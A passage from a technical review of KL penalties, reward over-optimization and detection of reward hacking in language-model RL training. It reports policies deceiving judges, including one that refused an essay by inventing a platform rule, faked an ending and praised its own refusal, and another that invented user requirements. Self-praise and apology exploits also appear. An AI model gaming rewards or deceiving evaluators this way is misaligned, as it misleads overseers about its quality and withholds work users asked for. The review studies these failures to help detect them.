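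Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, prove more generally that adding the penalty before normalising the rewards changes the objective, and they saw training collapse as a result. They instead normalise the original rewards first, then subtract from each token's normalised reward β times the sum of the log-ratios for that token and all later ones. This keeps the correct gradient of k1 and needs no extra passes through either model. In their main experiment with a large model, the model trained this way solved more mathematics problems within 16 attempts than one trained with the usual penalty in the loss, and it stayed closer to the reference policy.

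Shah and colleagues avoided the problem because their algorithms didn't divide by the standard deviation. For PPO and similar algorithms, k1 in the reward is a sound default. For GRPO, the correction by Yao and colleagues looks better in theory, but k3 in the loss has been used for much longer.

### PPO's clipping is a different limit

PPO and GRPO limit how far the policy moves through clipping, but this limit applies only to a single round of training, so it doesn't make the KL penalty redundant. Before each round, the algorithm saves a copy of the policy that generated the current samples. It then compares each token's new probability with its probability under that copy. With a typical limit of 0.2, raising a good token's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value doesn't improve the training objective further.

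Training replaces the saved copy every round, so the limit moves with the policy. A token whose probability starts at 5 percent can reach 6 percent after one round, 7.2 percent after two, and 31 percent after ten without exceeding the limit in any round. A KL penalty still compares the token's probability with the original 5 percent, so it penalizes the whole increase.

Clipping keeps one batch of samples from changing the policy too much, and the KL penalty discourages a large total change over many batches. Neither can replace the other, because a policy can gradually learn to exploit the reward model through hundreds of small, clipped updates, and a single overly large update can damage the policy before the penalty has any effect.

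### Giving β a scale

β means nothing without the scale of the reward, and the relevant measure of scale is the spread of the scores. When the reference's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best policy is σ²/(2β²) nats away, so the same β has very different effects with different reward models:

| β | Divergence of the best policy, σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
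| 1 | 0.1 nats | 0.5 nats | 2 nats |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 5.6 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 12.5 | 50 | 200 |

Developers can solve the formula for β to get a first guess at its value. A planned divergence of K nats gives β = σ/√(2K), which is 0.29σ for 6 nats. They can estimate σ by scoring a few hundred reference responses and taking the standard deviation separately for each prompt, because only differences within a prompt matter.

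The guess is rough. Real scores don't follow a normal distribution far into the tail, and the largest divergences in the table would require scores that few reward models ever give. Runs with a small β usually end long before they reach the best policy for that β, so the number of training steps limits the divergence too. (Whether the penalty achieves more than stopping early is a separate question, which depends on experiments.)

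GRPO divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation but doesn't rescale a penalty in the loss, so in terms of the original scores, the effective coefficient is roughly β times that standard deviation. With β = 0.05, it would be 0.1 for a prompt whose scores have a standard deviation of 2, and 0.0025 for a prompt with a standard deviation of 0.05. The penalty is therefore weakest when the scores barely differ, and such small differences are likely to be mostly noise. Leaving out prompts with a very small spread would be a simple precaution.

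### A fixed value, a sweep or a controller

The simplest approach is to choose one β and keep it for the whole run. The objective then stays the same throughout, and its exact solution describes what training is aiming for. Published values give some idea of the range:

| Setting | Reward | β |
|---|---|---|
| Current setting in open-instruct, an open training library, according to Lambert | Varies | 0.05 |
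| Shah and colleagues, fresh samples | Verifier | 0.05 to 1, with the best results at 0.05 |
| Shah and colleagues, older samples | Verifier | 0.005 |
| Best KL coefficient in the RLHF test by Laidlaw and colleagues | Reward model | 0.025 |

These values come from setups with different reward scales and ways of applying the penalty, so they are more useful as a range to search than as settings to copy.

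A sweep trains several policies with different penalty coefficients, such as 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, and compares the results. Spacing the values by a roughly constant factor makes sense because the right order of magnitude is usually the main uncertainty. Each value needs a full run, though shorter runs can rule out the extremes. The comparison needs judgments that didn't come from the training reward, because choosing by that reward would favour the weakest penalty.

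Ziegler and colleagues used a third approach, in which the developers choose a target divergence and a controller adjusts β to reach it. After each step, the controller calculates the relative error

e = (KL − target) / target,

limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e. Suppose the target is 6 nats and the policy is at 9. The error is 0.5, which the controller cuts to 0.2, so β rises by 2 percent. If the policy were at 6.6 nats, the error would be 0.1 and β would rise by 1 percent. β can never change by more than 2 percent in a step, so it takes at least 35 steps to double and 117 to grow tenfold. A bad starting value can therefore affect a good part of a short run.

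The controller's main advantage is that developers don't need to know the scale of the reward. If every score doubles, β eventually doubles too, and the policy ends up at about the same divergence. Lambert adds that runs with different random seeds reach the same KL budget, which makes them easier to compare.

But the controller also pushes the policy toward the target when it would otherwise stay below it. Suppose the target is 6 nats, and the policy has made the obvious improvements at 3 and has nothing left to learn. The controller keeps lowering β until the policy moves further, and the easiest remaining way to raise the reward may be an exploit. A fixed β would have let the policy stay where it was. Developers who use the controller should therefore test its target, just as they would test β. They could also run it briefly to find a β that gives a sensible divergence, then fix that value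 for the main run.

Developers now mostly use a small fixed β, or no penalty when the reward comes from a verifier. TRL, a popular library, has removed the controller.

### Laboratory recipes in 2025 and 2026

The recent agent recipes that omit the KL penalty are not evidence that it is out of date, because whether the penalty is needed depends on the kind of reward each recipe uses.

In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained open models of 2 to 27 billion parameters to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, using only rewards from verifiers. Lambert, a co-author, reports that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. They instead addressed a mismatch between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them, which can give the same token slightly different probabilities. Their algorithm ignores tokens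 where the difference is too large. They also used higher numerical precision and more responses per task, and found that more reliable test environments could let a run train smoothly for 1,000 steps instead of collapsing after 300.

A language model that reviewed the tasks judged 76 percent of their verifiers too weak to enforce a correct solution and found that 11 percent of the tasks revealed the answer. Ivison and colleagues had a model repair the tasks before the final training, which raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score on one terminal benchmark from 59.8 to 65.6 percent. Unlike a reward model, each verifier was a short program that a model could inspect and rewrite, so they could correct the reward directly.

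*GLM-5* (2026), the developers' report on that model, describes several training stages with different rewards. In the stage for mathematics, science and code, verifiers or judge models gave pass-or-fail rewards, and the developers removed the KL penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". The β of 2 in this stage's formula is a cutoff, not the strength of a penalty. The developers used it to discard tokens whose probabilities in the training and generating software differed by more than a factor of two.

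A later stage covers writing, conversation, translation and other tasks where the reward is partly learned. The reward combines fixed rules, reward models and LLM judges. According to *GLM-5*, reward models give steadier scores than judges but are easier to exploit. The developers also added answers by human experts to counter the wordy, formulaic style that models tend to develop when they learn only from model-written text. *GLM-5* doesn't mention a KL penalty when describing this stage, so the penalty's removal is only known to apply to the earlier stage.

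GLM-5's training ends with a stage that closely resembles a KL penalty without a reward. The policy writes responses to prompts from earlier stages, and the training signal for each token is the logarithm of the ratio of an earlier checkpoint's probability to the policy's own. On average, this signal is the negative of the policy's KL divergence from that checkpoint at each token. The stage is meant to recover skills that later stages had weakened. It may not remove exploits, because one of the checkpoints comes from the stage with learned rewards and may already have them.

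The Kimi models are the clearest case of a laboratory leaving out the penalty more widely. Lambert reports that the recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. Part of K2's reward was learned, because its training combined verifiers with the model's own judgments of its answers against rubrics. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding tasks, and the general tasks presumably include some that no program can check. Large developers can evidently train strong models on partly learned rewards without this penalty, but they also have verifiers for much of the training, many kinds of reward and enough staff to notice and correct problems.

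Lambert gives a technical reason for the change. An agent may take more than 20 turns to finish a task, and small differences between the generating and training software build up over those turns. In the terminal experiments, training was stable below 5 turns and became less stable beyond 10. Drift from the policy that generated the samples is then a more urgent problem than drift from the starting model, and a KL penalty measured against the starting model is poorly suited to controlling it.

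Pass-or-fail rewards also limit how far training pushes a policy from its reference. Even if the reference passes a test only once in a hundred tries, a policy can pass every time at a divergence of 4.6 nats, and from then on the reward doesn't push it to change further. A reward model can nearly always score some other response slightly higher, so it keeps pushing the policy to move. A team that relies on a single reward model is in a very different position from these laboratories, and a small penalty remains the sensible starting point for that team.

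## How much the penalty limits over-optimization: the experiments

The exact solution shows that a strong enough penalty keeps a rare exploit rare. It doesn't show how quickly real reward models fail as a policy moves away from its reference, or whether a penalty works better than stopping training earlier. Experiments on both questions usually use a large model as the true reward. The best-known experiment found that the penalty limits how far a policy moves but doesn't make it better at a given distance from the reference. Other results are more favourable to the penalty, partly because they compare different things.

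### Summaries that people came to like less

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train a series of policies to summarise Reddit posts, with the same early version of a reward model but a different penalty coefficient for each policy. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with ones written by the people who had posted. Light optimization improved the summaries. With weaker penalties, labellers liked the summaries less even though the reward model predicted further improvement, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries.

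One policy ended up about 250 nats from the SFT model, or more than 5 nats per token, since the summaries had fewer than 48 tokens. The policy typically gave a token it wrote about 180 times the probability that the SFT model did.

Tests of the later reward models found errors that a policy could exploit. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't ask for advice, the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model usually scored a summary higher when "What should I do?" was added at the end. The 6.7-billion-parameter model was biased towards longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, this model scored the improved version higher about 65 percent of the time, while other people preferred it about 76 percent of the time.

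A measure can also become less useful even when no one trains on it. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57 percent of comparisons between SFT summaries, but on only about 50 percent of those between the trained policy's summaries, no better than chance. The reward models still agreed with labellers 62 percent of the time.

The experiment demonstrates over-optimization with real human judgments, but it provides little evidence about the penalty's own merits. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty coefficient to control how hard they optimized, and they had no separate runs that reached the same distances from the reference policy by stopping early.

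### A gold model in place of people

Tracing the whole rise and fall in response quality takes more human judgments than most researchers can afford. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human judges with a gold reward model, the 6-billion-parameter model OpenAI had built for InstructGPT. They sampled pairs of responses and labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 synthetic comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest.

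They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, either with PPO or by best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with the gold model. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except in the experiment about the penalty itself. To make scores comparable, they shifted the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 and scaled them to a variance of 1.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and scored 0.95 on the proxy and 0.55 on the gold model. Scores on single prompts are erratic, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts.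 The gold model is an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, since it scored the pothole response higher than the correct answer, "A sponge".

### The two curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues tried several formulas and found that the average gold score follows

G(d) = d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n, and

G(d) = d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning.

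The constant a describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and b describes how strongly over-optimization lowers it. Both are fitted to data, and they differ between the two methods and between reward models. The paper calls them α and β, but its β is not the penalty coefficient.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at

d = a / 2b,

with a height of a²/4b. (A caption in the paper gives a/2b as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b · log d − b. Setting this to zero gives log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

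d = exp(a/b − 1),

with a height of b · exp(a/b − 1).

Purely as an illustration of the formulas, suppose that a = 1 for best-of-n and a = 0.6 for reinforcement learning, with b = 0.2 for both.

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.29 |
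| 55 | 7.4 | Out of reach | 1.48 (peak) |
| 100 | 10 | Out of reach | 1.40 |
| 225 | 15 | Out of reach | 0.88 |

Best-of-n peaks at 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 draws. Reinforcement learning peaks at 55 nats, which best-of-n could reach only with more than 10²⁴ draws. In the real experiments, too, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to over-optimize it. An amount of divergence that is harmless under one method can therefore do serious damage under the other. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Similarly, human labellers in an earlier study by Stiennon and colleagues judged PPO and best-of-n summaries about equally good at the same average reward, even though the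 PPO policy had moved further from the reference policy.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. The proxy score grew roughly in proportion to d over long distances, but they found no simple formula that fitted it well.

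### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the gold score and the proxy's error are independent and both follow normal distributions centred on zero. The expected gold score of a response with proxy score p is then

p · Var(gold) / [ Var(gold) + Var(error) ].

If the two variances are equal, the expected gold score is half the proxy score, so a response with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold score of 2. Responses with higher proxy scores are still better on average, so under these assumptions more optimization never does harm.

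The gold score fell in the experiments, so some errors must have been of a different kind. Gao and colleagues mainly blame text unlike the reward model's training data, such as answers far longer than any in that data. They link random error to a smaller a, and unfamiliar text to b. This reading of the constants is plausible, but the two kinds of error may not be so distinct in practice.

### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

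Larger reward models were more robust, and the constants changed smoothly with the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, the constant a stayed almost the same across sizes, and the benefit came from a lower b. The peak depends exponentially on b. In the illustrative case, lowering b from 0.2 to 0.15 would move the peak from 55 nats to 403 and roughly double its height, from 1.48 to 3.01. This also makes the peak hard to predict from a fitted curve, because a small error in b becomes a large error in the recommended distance.

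More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data barely helped. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the average loss to 0.686 and four passes brought it to 0.684, while a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. These labels always agreed with the gold model, so a project that uses human labels, which include disagreements and mistakes, probably needs more comparisons.

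There was weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to over-optimization, whether they reached that loss through a larger model or more data. If that holds more widely, developers can choose whichever is cheaper.

Making the policy larger did not make it better at finding the reward model's errors. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training. But the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes and warn that policies capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model might not follow the same curves.

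They also used the formula to estimate the benefit of fitting a new reward model partway through training. If k reward models each cover an equal share of the distance d, the predicted gold score rises by b · d · log k. At the peak of the illustrative curve, a second reward model would add about 1.0 to a score of 1.48. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. The paper doesn't test either assumption.

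### The penalty as early stopping

To test the penalty, Gao and colleagues varied its coefficient, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence from the reference policy, runs with and without a penalty had about the same gold score. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle closer to the reference policy.

Suppose a run without a penalty passes 20 nats at step 300 and keeps going, while a run with a penalty levels off at 20 nats. According to this result, the penalised run's final policy is no better than the other run's checkpoint from step 300, so the penalty has had the same effect on quality as stopping early.

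The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, as the exact solution predicts. But it did not measurably raise the gold score, so the gap between the two scores was wider in the penalised runs. Gao and colleagues therefore left the penalty out of their other experiments.

Even when training with and without a penalty gives equal quality, the two differ in practice. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. On the illustrative curve, a run that went on 20 percent too long would lose only 2 percent of its peak gold score, but one that ran twice as long as it should would lose almost 40 percent. With a well-chosen penalty, running too long does less harm because the policy's distance from the reference settles. On the other hand, a single run without a penalty passes through many distances,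 and developers can compare its checkpoints with much less compute than a separate run for every value of β would take.

Gao and colleagues caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. They mostly used default settings for PPO, whose clipping already slows the policy's movement. They could not explain why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty. The gold model and the proxies also came from the same model family, so they may have shared errors that real human judgments would have exposed.

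### Direct preference methods

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO still over-optimizes without a separate reward model to exploit. The experiments covered DPO and two related methods, SLiC and IPO, on summaries of Reddit posts. All three methods widen the gap between the chosen response's log-ratio and the rejected one's. DPO never stops widening it, SLiC stops once the gap reaches a target, and IPO also narrows the gap if it overshoots. The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

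All three methods over-optimized. As β decreased and the policies moved further from the reference, the share of comparisons they won rose and then fell. In runs with a weak constraint, the best checkpoint often came after a quarter of the data, and further training made the summaries worse. A developer who always trains for one full pass through the data can therefore miss the best policy.

IPO moved less far from the reference policy at the same β and was less prone to over-optimization, most clearly in the largest model. The smallest model moved furthest and began to deteriorate almost at once. This differs from Gao's finding that policy size barely matters, but in a direct method the same network is both the policy and the implicit reward model, so a small policy is also a weak reward model.

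The reinforcement learning formula from Gao's team fitted the results well, with half the error of a curve quadratic in the KL divergence. But a curve quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data confirm a rise and a fall but don't favour either formula.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. For example, three responses might be equally likely under the reference. One rater prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has judged the third. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever the policy gives the first two equally often, whether it gives each half the time or almost always gives the third. Any dataset of real text likewise leaves all but a tiny fraction of possible responses unjudged. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods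 shifted substantial probability to responses that were not in the data.

Correcting for length improved the results when summaries of equal length were compared, but over-optimization remained and may have become worse. The implicit reward model's accuracy on comparisons was a poor predictor of the policy's quality.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) modifies DPO with importance sampling, which reweights examples from one distribution so that they can stand in for examples from another. Judged by a gold reward model, the modified method won more comparisons on average than the alternatives. Under a weak constraint, it stayed much closer to the reference and did not over-optimize, which the paper compares to early stopping. At β = 0.1, it moved further from the reference than the other methods and still did better, so the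 same β led to different distances depending on the loss.

### Penalty weights from 0 to 0.1 with an LLM judge

In their 2026 study of reasoning judges, Liu and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with newer models and a different kind of reward. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which graded responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges on these grades, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these judges gave a score directly, and others reasoned first. The researchers then used each judge's scores as the reward to train three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. Finally, the gold judge graded the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

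Every policy trained with a judge that scored directly exploited the reward. Most reached the top score of 9 from their training judge, while their gold scores rose at first and then fell sharply. A larger judge generally delayed the fall and raised the peak gold score, much as a larger reward model did in Gao's experiments, but even the largest judge didn't prevent the fall.

Liu and colleagues then tested KL penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, using the largest direct judge and the policy based on Llama-3.1-8B. The policy exploited the judge at every weight. They conclude that their finding is consistent with Gao's, and they left the penalty out of their main experiments.

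In describing the sweep, they write that the policies could reach high rewards from the training judge when the penalty weight was larger than 0.01, but they may have meant "smaller". A heavier penalty should make high rewards harder to reach, and most of their runs with no penalty had already reached the top score. The difference affects what the sweep shows about the penalty. If policies with the heaviest weights still reached top scores, those weights were too light to restrain them. Otherwise, the penalty did hold down the training judge's scores, and the policies exploited the judge anyway.

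The sweep also tracks scores by training step, not by KL divergence, so unlike Gao's experiment, it can't show whether penalised and unpenalised policies were equally good at the same distance from the reference policy. It is still good evidence that none of these weights made a long run safe from over-optimization.

### Reasoning judges and a policy that fooled the gold judge

Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem. Policies trained with these judges, without a KL penalty, earned high scores from both the training judge and the gold judge. The table compares some of the judges. Agreement measures how well a judge's scores match the gold judge's on new responses, where 100 is perfect.

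| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement | Gold score later in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores directly | 87.8 | Falls |
| 14B, scores directly with a rubric from the gold judge | 89.7 | Falls |
| 8B, reasons, trained only by reinforcement learning | 86.0 | Falls |
| 8B, reasons, first trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rises |
| 4B, reasons, first trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rises |

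How often a judge agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of responses did not predict these outcomes. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge less often than the 14-billion-parameter direct judge did, but the policies trained with it earned far higher gold scores. Imitating the gold judge's reasoning mattered most, and policies did worse with judges that had learned from shorter explanations.

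When the researchers read the responses, they found that the policies had learned to deceive the gold judge. When a user asked for an essay about the habits people should change to succeed, the Llama policy refused and claimed that a platform rule forbade essays. It then wrote text that made the response appear to have ended, praised its own refusal, and added an invented rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The gold judge treated the rule as genuine and scored the refusal 9. The policy used this strategy consistently across the 100 responses the researchers inspected.

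The gold judge already had instructions to give low marks to responses written to manipulate the score. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, but it kept working.

It also worked on a different judge. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark in which a language model, here GPT-4.1, compares each response with one from a baseline model. On the creative-writing part, the Llama policy scored 89.6 percent, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4. On difficult practical prompts, it scored only 39.1 percent. Another policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on the practical prompts. This policy made up requirements that its own response met and added them to the user's request, so GPT-4.1 marked the other response down for missing them. The policies based on Qwen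 models scored lower on the benchmark.

These results make every experiment that uses a gold model harder to interpret, because a rising gold score is evidence of improvement only while the gold model remains hard to fool. The smaller judges learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and may have picked up its blind spots, which would explain why a policy trained to fool them also learned to fool the gold judge.

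These results also complicate early stopping. The gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, presumably once the policies had learned the trick. Developers who picked the checkpoint with the highest gold score would have picked one of the worst. Stopping at step 500 might have avoided the trick, but the gold scores were still rising then, so developers relying on them would have had no reason to stop.

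The KL penalty might not have prevented it either. Suppose the reference policy produced such a response once in a billion times. A model that always produced it would have a KL divergence of 20.7 nats from the reference. At β = 0.1, this would lower the reward by about 2.1 points if training subtracts the whole penalty from the judge's score. Raising the score from 6 to 9 would add 3 points, more than the penalty removes.

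### Why the results differ

The studies seem to conflict partly because one compares finished runs, while another compares policies at equal distances from the reference policy. In the RLHF test by Laidlaw's team, training with the best KL penalty ended with true reward slightly above the reference policy's, while training without a penalty ended far below it. This is compatible with Gao's result, because the unpenalised run may have passed through a good policy before reaching a bad one.

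How much the penalty helps also depends on the kind of error in the reward. A KL penalty is very large for gibberish like that in Ziegler's experiment, but much smaller for fluent text that exploits the reward. The penalty can therefore look essential when a crude reward gives gibberish high scores, and nearly useless when a judge's mistakes are on fluent text.

The penalty weights that Liu and colleagues tried may also have had less effect than their values suggest. Their version of GRPO puts the penalty in the loss, so its effective strength depends on the spread of the judge's scores. That spread shrinks as a policy's scores approach the maximum of 9, so the penalty would be weakest late in the run, when exploitation was worst. If the standard deviation fell to 0.2 points, for example, a weight of 0.1 would act like a coefficient of only 0.02.

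A much heavier penalty can also limit useful changes to the policy. The experiments in *ARMOR* (2026) began at the stage of training where over-optimization appears and used the best policy so far as the reference. At β = 0.1, training improved the policy briefly and then became unstable. At β = 1, the penalty limited all changes, including useful ones.

Some evidence suggests that the penalty can do more than stop a run early. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that periodically replacing the reference worked better in summarisation experiments than gradually lowering β with a fixed reference, although in theory both methods produce the same series of optimal policies. If only the distance from the original model mattered, the two should have done equally well.

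In all of these explanations, the penalty does not correct the reward model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control "a last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without fixing it. Gao's experiments fit that description, since a stronger penalty only changed where the policy stopped on the gold curve, while larger reward models and more comparisons raised the curve.

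Developers can test on their own task whether the penalty does more than stopping the run early. They can save about twenty checkpoints from a run with little or no penalty, measure each one's KL divergence from the reference policy, and train two or three policies with different penalties. People can then compare each penalised policy with the checkpoint at the same divergence, without knowing which is which. If people have no preference, a single run with checkpoints can find a good stopping point with less training. If people prefer the penalised policies, the penalty is worth tuning.

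## Telling exploitation from improvement during a run

A rising proxy reward isn't enough to decide whether to continue a training run, stop it, or go back to an earlier checkpoint, because it rises both when the policy improves and when the policy learns to exploit the reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini's rubric-based scores as the reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the same answers to questions from another benchmark. Both scores rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2 percent, while GPT-4o-mini's went on rising to 72 percent.

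A plateau in the reward doesn't distinguish exploitation from improvement. The policy may have learned all it can, the KL penalty may offset any further gain in reward, or the responses may have reached the top of the judge's scale. In the last case the responses can still get worse, because the policy can replace good ones with exploits that score just as well.

Wahi reports a case where the proxy rose but task performance didn't change. The case involved prompt optimization, which revises a model's instructions instead of its weights. One revision raised a judge's pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model identified defects no more precisely than before.

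### What to log

The signals below are easy to record because the training code already has the responses, scores and probabilities. None of them proves exploitation, but they help developers decide when to look more closely.

| Pattern | Harmless explanation | Worrying explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward jumps within a few dozen steps | The policy has learned the right format | It has found an exploit | Responses from before and after the jump |
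| Scores bunch at the top of the scale | The prompts have become easy | One trick earns top marks everywhere | The highest-scoring responses |
| KL divergence suddenly grows faster | A useful change of style | A new habit is spreading, or the code has a bug | The prompts with the largest divergence |
| Responses get longer | They cover more | They contain padding | Whether scores still rise among responses of equal length |
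| The same phrases recur across prompts | A consistent layout | A template that scores well | How often the phrases appeared early in the run |
| Refusals or apologies become common | The batch has more unsafe prompts | The reward model overrates them | Refusals of ordinary requests |

The last pattern has happened in practice. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores. The policy apologised more and more, and the run collapsed.

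Developers who combine several rewards should log each one separately. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a troubleshooting guide for runs with verifiable rewards, recommends checking the reward's components first when the reward rises but test results fall. In one of Verma's own runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A sudden rise in the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, is another warning sign.

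These logs have two limitations. Counting known features, such as length, can't reveal an exploit that nobody has thought of. The KL divergence doesn't show whether a change is good or bad, and it may hardly register some harmful changes. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a policy can adopt a sycophantic tone while barely increasing its total KL divergence.

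### Auditing the judge before training

An audit before the run can suggest which features to count. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether such an audit can predict the first exploit. Their policy answered mathematics problems, and an LLM judge compared its answers with reference answers. Judges of this kind sometimes accept text that contains no answer at all. The researchers took 14 patterns of such text from earlier work and calculated each pattern's exposure, the number of rewards it should earn per training step at the start of the run:

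exposure = responses per step × chance that the policy produces the pattern × chance that the judge accepts it.

They estimated the judge's acceptance rate on 471 problems and the policy's production rate from 4,000 samples. Suppose a step has 256 responses. If the policy produces pattern A 2 percent of the time and the judge accepts it 60 percent of the time, A earns about 3.1 rewards per step. If the policy produces pattern B 0.5 percent of the time and the judge accepts it 90 percent of the time, B earns about 1.2. The policy is therefore likely to exploit A first, although the judge accepts a higher share of B responses.

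The untrained policy produced the patterns only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues mixed them into the SFT data, each at 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples. They then ran 36 training runs with seven judges and no KL penalty, and 12 of the runs led to exploitation. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. Predictions based only on the judge's acceptance rate would have been correct in 6 of these runs, and predictions based only on the policy's production rate in 2. In six further runs, the researchers added only two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors predicted different patterns would take hold first. The prediction based on exposure was correct in all six.

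A judge's ordinary accuracy poorly predicted whether it would be exploited. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9 percent accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the one with 93.3 percent accuracy was exploited in only one of three.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Under GRPO, an accepted exploit gets a larger advantage when most of the honest attempts at the same problem fail. This advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. Developers who can check only some prompts should probably start with the hardest.

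The audit predicted the first exploit but not which one might replace it. The experiments used a small policy, known patterns and artificially high starting rates. Nobody has a complete list of possible exploits for advice or essays, but developers can try a similar audit. They can add self-praise, invented sources or an apology to mediocre responses, measure how often the score rises, and count how often the reference policy already produces each feature.

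Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found another early clue. They gave responses a bonus for a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words, and recorded when the policy began to exploit it. Exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It tended to begin sooner when the feature was more common in good responses than in bad ones during the first 60 steps, presumably because training was then reinforcing the feature along with the good responses.

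### Judges from other model families

The cheapest independent check is to have other language models mark a fixed set of responses every 20 to 50 steps. These models should come from different families than the training judge, so they are less likely to share its errors. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge. If a run scores 512 responses per step, using such a judge for every response would multiply the cost of judging by 20, while having it mark 300 responses every 20 steps would add about 60 percent.

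The size of the gap between two judges' scores is weak evidence of exploitation, because one judge may be stricter. In that study, the gap was 29 percentage points before it widened to 44. A constant difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises, so scores moving in opposite directions are a better warning. They don't prove exploitation, because a judge's errors can change as the policy changes. Agreement between the judges doesn't prove improvement either, as the gold judge that accepted invented rules showed.

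Detecting exploitation also depends on the choice of test. When Wang and colleagues rewarded self-praise, the policy scored 23.7 percent on a strict test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 percent for a policy trained without that reward. But on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole responses, the self-praising policy scored slightly higher, at 10.5 against 8.5 percent, so developers who used only that benchmark would have seen no damage.

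### Judge errors and gaps in the rubric

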